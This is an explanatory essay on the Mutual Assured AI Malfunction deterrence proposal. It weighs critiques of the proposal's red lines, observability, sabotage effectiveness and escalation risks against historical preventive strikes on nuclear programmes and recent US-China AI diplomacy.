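Vaccine stockpiles and software updates limit the harm a technology can do once many people have it. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would act much earlier, by discouraging states from building the most dangerous AI. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

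Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from the premise that no great power will accept a rival's bid for dominance through superintelligence. The only state with superintelligence might design new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even escape nuclear retaliation. Its rivals could not rely on its promise to use the system peacefully, and they would also be in danger if it lost control of the system. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore expect great powers to sabotage such a project before it succeeds, and they want governments to turn that expectation into a deterrent.

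The project they fear most is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, explains that a recursion could speed up research so much that a small lead became insurmountable. People would also oversee much less of the work, so the developer would be more likely to lose control.

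A state that detected such a project would respond in steps, which MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes as an escalation ladder. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Spy on the rival's laboratories and data centres.
2. Sabotage the project secretly, for example by degrading a training run.
3. Attack its computers openly.
4. Strike data centres with missiles or drones.
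5. Threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Starting low gives the rival a chance to back down, and lets the attacker find out whether a mild step is enough.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes measures to keep MAIM stable. States would tell each other which projects they would attack and how they would escalate. They would build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people, and would avoid hardening them against sabotage. Inspections would help states distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that serves ordinary customers. A minimal version of MAIM needs no treaty, but the more stable versions include verification and enforcement.

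### Whether states would fear a rival's lead enough

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that a lead in AI would bring dominance. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to give a state high confidence in a disarming first strike. A nuclear-armed state that fell behind could therefore still resist coercion, so it would have less reason to take extreme measures. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so there would be no single moment when one state could dominate the rest.

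Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, and that states can't base their security on the hope that the companies are wrong. This reasonably explains what governments might fear, but it doesn't show that they will fear it enough to act. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that most people regard training an AI model as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous. A government would need great confidence in the danger before it reversed that judgment. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change, as they did over nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930.

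### The reversal of nuclear deterrence

MAIM depends on projects that stay vulnerable, whereas nuclear stability depended on forces that could survive.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Act it discourages | Using a weapon | Building superintelligence |
| When the other side responds | After an attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What must stay vulnerable | Cities | AI projects |
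| What must survive | Enough weapons to retaliate | The means to spy and sabotage |
| Effect of protecting the main sites | Hardened missile silos reassure both sides | Hardened data centres alarm the rival |

A buried data centre is therefore like a missile shield over a city. It would free its owner to do what the threat of attack is supposed to prevent, even though it looks defensive. Mazarr objects that MAIM would require both sides to always be ready to strike first, whereas peace in the Cold War came from neither side being able to do so successfully.

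Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, including a clear trigger, a visible attack, a known culprit and retaliation that almost certainly succeeds. They find that MAIM lacks some of these and may lack the others. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test because MAIM relies on neither retaliation nor attribution. They argue that a project's owner has reason to fear sabotage even if nobody could prove who did it. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They want MAIM to last only some years, until states can move to something easier to verify.

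Their reply deals with attribution and the survival of retaliatory forces. Deterrence still requires a clear trigger, a view of what the rival is doing, and an attack that works.

### Agreeing on a red line

Hendrycks's example of a red line is a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. MIRI objects that this is about the last point at which anyone could react. It also expects developers to approach the line gradually, with each new model doing a little more of the research, so that no single step would justify an attack. METR estimates that AI help already accounts for most of the speed-up at Anthropic. If that is right, the company has moved a long way towards automated research without any obvious point at which a rival could have said it had gone too far.

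Moving the line back to models that are merely capable of automated research would not solve the problem. Developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can make it more capable after training. A model that is better at ordinary programming is also likely to be better at AI research, so a ban on models that can automate research would also block much of the progress in ordinary programming.

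Hendrycks and Khoja respond that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. But a blackout is obvious even if the threshold for retaliation is vague, whereas a recursion could begin inside a data centre without any visible change.

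They also suggest that better transparency would let states commit to earlier lines with a wider margin of safety. MIRI thinks this argument is circular, because a state is supposed to win inspections by threatening to attack any project that crosses the line, but without inspections it can't tell when a project has crossed it. MIRI would instead draw the line at making advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily. This would delay many useful kinds of AI along with the dangerous ones.

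### Detecting a project in time

Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), gives four reasons why states would misjudge each other's progress:

- They would watch chips and data centres, but better algorithms can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that had needed relatively little computing power.
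- A breakthrough might come faster than spies could report it and leaders could respond.
- At least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, some at several sites, so there is a great deal to watch.
- Spying on a project looks much like preparing to steal from it, and may raise tension by itself.

A state watching rival AI projects might miss a real bid for dominance and lose everything, or mistake a new cloud service for a bid and start a war. The more it fears being dominated, the less evidence it will require before attacking. Suppose that being dominated would be ten times as bad as the war an attack might cause, and that an attack would certainly work. The state should then attack whenever it thinks the chance of a bid is above 10 per cent. If 5 per cent of the projects it watches are real bids, and its spies flag 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the harmless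 ones, about two-thirds of the flagged projects will be harmless. The state would still attack every flagged project, because the chance that each is a real bid is 32 per cent, well above its threshold.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could cause premature attacks, but say that any race to superintelligence carries this risk. They also say that in most projections a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, similarly judges that progress at this speed would probably give China time to notice and respond.

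That is reassuring only if the state notices the recursion early. If a recursion takes six months and spies need four to become confident that it is happening, the state has only two months to warn the rival, wait for an answer and escalate gradually, which is supposed to make MAIM safer than a sudden attack.

Sarah Kreps, writing in the same volume as Fearon, argues that the greatest danger lies in a long period before advanced AI arrives, when states don't know what their rivals have. If she is right, sabotage could prolong that period by slowing progress. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks the danger is speed, because it encourages developers to neglect safety and security. That would be a reason to favour delay.

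### Whether sabotage would delay a project enough

MIRI doubts that sabotage could stop a determined state. Developers track a model's performance and save copies during training, so they can return to an earlier copy if an attacker corrupts a run. Attacks on hardware would have to reach many kinds of equipment belonging to different companies, and operators could switch off machines that were not yet damaged. In the two tabletop exercises MIRI cites, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other secretly, but both kept making progress.

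Suppose a project has a year of work left, and a rival sabotages it every six months. The table shows how long the project takes, depending on how much progress each attack destroys.

| Progress lost in each attack | Time to finish |
|---|---|
| 1 month | About 14 months |
| 3 months | 18 months |
| 5 months | 3½ years |
| 6 months | Never |

Sabotage has only a modest effect unless each attack undoes most of the work done since the last one. The attacker must also keep finding new ways in as the target learns from each attack.

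MAIM's defenders can reply that sabotage needs only to remove the rival's lead. One of them argues, in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, that the gap between states matters more than how advanced either one is. On this view, stealing a rival's model also counts as a maiming attack, because it narrows the gap. If the leader is four months ahead, a four-month delay or a stolen copy would be enough. Theft might also be less provocative than a missile. But two states would then have a dangerous model instead of one, so theft would do nothing about the risk that a developer loses control.

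The threat of sabotage also may not deter a state from pursuing a project, even if sabotage would delay it. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argue in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that a state loses about as much by stopping its project as by having a rival destroy it, so it may as well keep going and hope that the sabotage fails.

Let V be the value of success, c the cost of the project, and L any further harm the saboteur would do. If s is the chance that sabotage succeeds, the threat deters only if

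s > (V − c) / (V + L)

The table sets V at 1,000 and c at 10.

| Further harm to the target (L) | Chance of successful sabotage needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | About 50% |
| 10,000 | 9% |

In the first row, MAIM is pure deterrence by denial, so sabotage must be almost certain to work. In the lower rows, sabotage can be less certain because the saboteur also threatens punishment. MIRI also concludes that, since sabotage probably can't guarantee that an AI project fails, MAIM would have to rely on threats against targets other than AI, which are more likely to lead to war.

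Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can be useful even if a rival continues its AI project. The rival would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. It might choose slower methods that are less likely to provoke an attack. If it ignored every warning, others would at least know what it intended. These are real benefits, but they would come from slowing a race that deterrence had failed to prevent.

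### Restraint after a strike

The rival might also retaliate. Mazarr, restating the RAND critique, says that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A state that believed it was nearly too late to stop its rival might still try a smaller attack. The result, in the critique's words, could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

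Wildeford and Delaney add that the target could deter the saboteur. If Washington might respond to a severe cyberattack with nuclear weapons, Beijing may prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja regard sabotage as self-defence against a bid for total power, and expect other governments to come to see it that way. But the target's government, whose reaction matters most, would be the least likely to agree.

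Mueller, writing in the same volume as Fearon, expects nuclear and conventional forces to discourage large attacks on either country's AI industry. Small or deniable attacks are much harder to deter. A promise to respond in kind is also not much of a threat to a state that is losing the race, since that state has less to lose. Mueller compares such a state to a chess player who gladly gives up a rook to take the opponent's queen.

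Arnold fears a spiral like the one between Schelling's homeowner and burglar, in which each state attacks because it expects the other to attack first. This seems less likely than he suggests. Shooting the burglar stops him from shooting back, but destroying a rival's data centres would not stop the rival from attacking one's own with missiles or hackers. The motive to strike first would be much stronger if the rival's AI might soon be able to block sabotage. Mazarr and his colleagues expect the first state to reach superintelligence to gain this ability, so the danger would be greatest just before sabotage stopped working.

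MAIM's defenders also want covert sabotage to warn the target without provoking retaliation, but these goals are hard to combine. Hendrycks and Khoja say the early steps on the ladder would communicate growing alarm. But a warning works only if the target knows who sent it and why, and that knowledge makes retaliation more likely. The Iranian engineers who blamed faulty parts for Stuxnet's damage, for example, received no warning.

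### The record of preventive attacks

States have considered preventive attacks on nuclear programmes since the 1940s. The table gives the damage and estimated delay in the cases most relevant to MAIM.

| Case | Damage | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| China, 1963–64 | None, because the United States decided not to attack | Four or five years at best, had it attacked |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor | Disputed |
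| Iran, about 2009–10 | Stuxnet broke roughly 1,000 centrifuges | From almost none to two years |
| Iran, June 2025 | Israel and the United States bombed the main nuclear sites | From a few months to two years |

*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, by William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson (2000), describes the first case. In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow sound out Khrushchev about stopping China's bomb, possibly by force, but Khrushchev was not interested. A 1964 State Department study concluded that an attack would only delay China's program, and that a small Chinese arsenal would not change much. That September, President Johnson's advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack.

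China tested a nuclear bomb the next month. American analysts had expected it to use plutonium and had concentrated on a suspected reactor, but the bomb used enriched uranium from a plant they did not think was ready. An attack on the suspected reactor would have left that plant untouched. China also became a less aggressive nuclear power than many Americans had feared, so an attack might have started a war because of a mistaken forecast.

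Five years later the Soviet Union considered the same idea. In August 1969, after border fighting with China, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to an attack on Chinese nuclear sites. The Soviet Union did not attack. China was frightened enough to disperse its leaders, put its forces on alert and open talks about the border, but it kept its nuclear weapons.

Israel's attack on Osirak in June 1981 destroyed the reactor, and Iraq still had no bomb when it went to war with the United States ten years later. Supporters of the attack take this as proof that it worked. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack increased the long-term danger. Before it, Iraq was drifting towards the ability to build a bomb, and French technicians and international inspectors could watch the reactor. Afterwards, Saddam Hussein began a secret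 uranium enrichment programme with more money and staff, which inspectors did not uncover until after the 1991 war. The attack probably closed Iraq's most visible route to a bomb but made Saddam more determined to find another.

Estimates of what Stuxnet achieved differ even more. MIRI uses an estimate that it damaged about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have affected. The journalist David Sanger reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials thought it had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka replied in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) that the evidence of serious damage was inconclusive, and that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium had grown during the attacks. Iran replaced the broken machines and invested in its own hackers, whom American officials later blamed for attacks on American banks.

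MIRI takes the low figure as a sign that sabotage of AI hardware would also be incomplete. But Stuxnet's designers wanted the damage to look like ordinary failures, which limited how much they could break at once. A saboteur who did not care about secrecy might break more, but could probably do so only once.

In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. A leaked early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Iran responded by suspending cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. The attackers therefore gained time but knew less about what remained. When they attacked again early in 2026, inspectors were already shut out of the bombed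 sites, so outsiders had little basis for estimating any further delay. In March, during the fighting, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

The best precedent for MAIM may be Israel's destruction in September 2007 of a reactor that Syria was secretly building with North Korean help. Israel did not admit to the attack for more than a decade, which let Syria pretend that it had lost nothing important. Syria did not retaliate or rebuild. But it had depended on foreign help and a single site, unlike the United States and China with AI.

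In all the attacks that went ahead, the target had no nuclear weapons and was weaker than the states attacking it. The United States and the Soviet Union held back from attacking China, even though it was much weaker than either. These cases give little reason to think the United States or China would readily bomb the other's data centres today.

A delay of a few months might matter more for AI, because the leading states may be only months apart. The delay might also make the next project harder to find. Ho and colleagues estimated that training efficiency improves sixfold each year. At that rate, a developer that lost a year would need only a sixth of the computing power to train the same model, and could rebuild in smaller, better-hidden data centres, as Iraq did when it moved from a visible reactor to a secret programme.

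### When a state would attack a rival's AI project

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND paper, examines what would lead a government to launch such an attack and judges the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. According to findings quoted in the newsletter Import AI, the decision depends on how leaders expect the balance of power to shift, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The danger is greatest if leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting reward for being first.

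Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This is a problem for MAIM, which relies mainly on lagging states to restrain the leader. The leader would have better weapons and more to protect, and its rivals' projects would be less advanced. The leader could use the same methods of sabotage to keep its rivals behind.

Beliefs about AGI may matter more than the technology itself. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted the US government to respond more aggressively. Mueller therefore advises a country that is ahead not to exaggerate the military value of AGI. MAIM depends on governments taking the danger seriously enough to threaten an attack, but persuading them of the danger may also make them more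 likely to attack.

China's leaders might also see no reason to attack. Mueller suggests that they could let American companies pay for the breakthroughs, steal or copy the results, and try to put them to better use. In that case, sabotaging American data centres would deprive Beijing of useful research.

Several of the RAND researchers would rather make AI projects harder to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry resilient enough to ride out an attack, drawing on the way survivable forces steadied the nuclear rivalry. Mazarr wants the United States and China to protect their infrastructure and wider societies, and to promise not to attack each other's AI development.

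Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secret, heavily protected race would cause panic. Their objection is strongest if superintelligence would bring dominance, because a rival would find a protected project more frightening than an exposed one. If progress is gradual and nuclear retaliation survives, a protected data centre threatens nobody and removes a temptation to attack. The choice between MAIM and resilience therefore depends largely on whether superintelligence would bring dominance, a premise Fearon disputes. A government can pursue some of both, but Mueller points out that it can't maximise both protection to deter attacks and vulnerability to reassure its rival.

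### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI risks but have not adopted anything like MAIM. Progress was slow after their 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), China raised AI as an area for cooperation when Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but no discussions had followed by May 2026.

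The United States and China went further in September 2026, when Xi visited the White House. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) reports that the United States announced, in its account of the meeting, a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China said in its account that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent misuse, and that AI must stay under human control.

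The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included a commitment to human involvement.

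Lonergan would judge these arrangements as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. She argues that they are not arms control, because they neither restrain AI development nor include verification or enforcement. As confidence-building measures, they could be useful even if both countries continue to race. The Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow gave leaders a quicker way to explain themselves in a crisis, even though it did not limit missiles.

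An incident channel would do little to settle where a red line is or whether a secret project has crossed it. It could help more with accidents like the Hugging Face intrusion, because Washington could warn Beijing before Chinese investigators mistook one for the start of a sabotage campaign. But both governments would have to be willing to talk. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.
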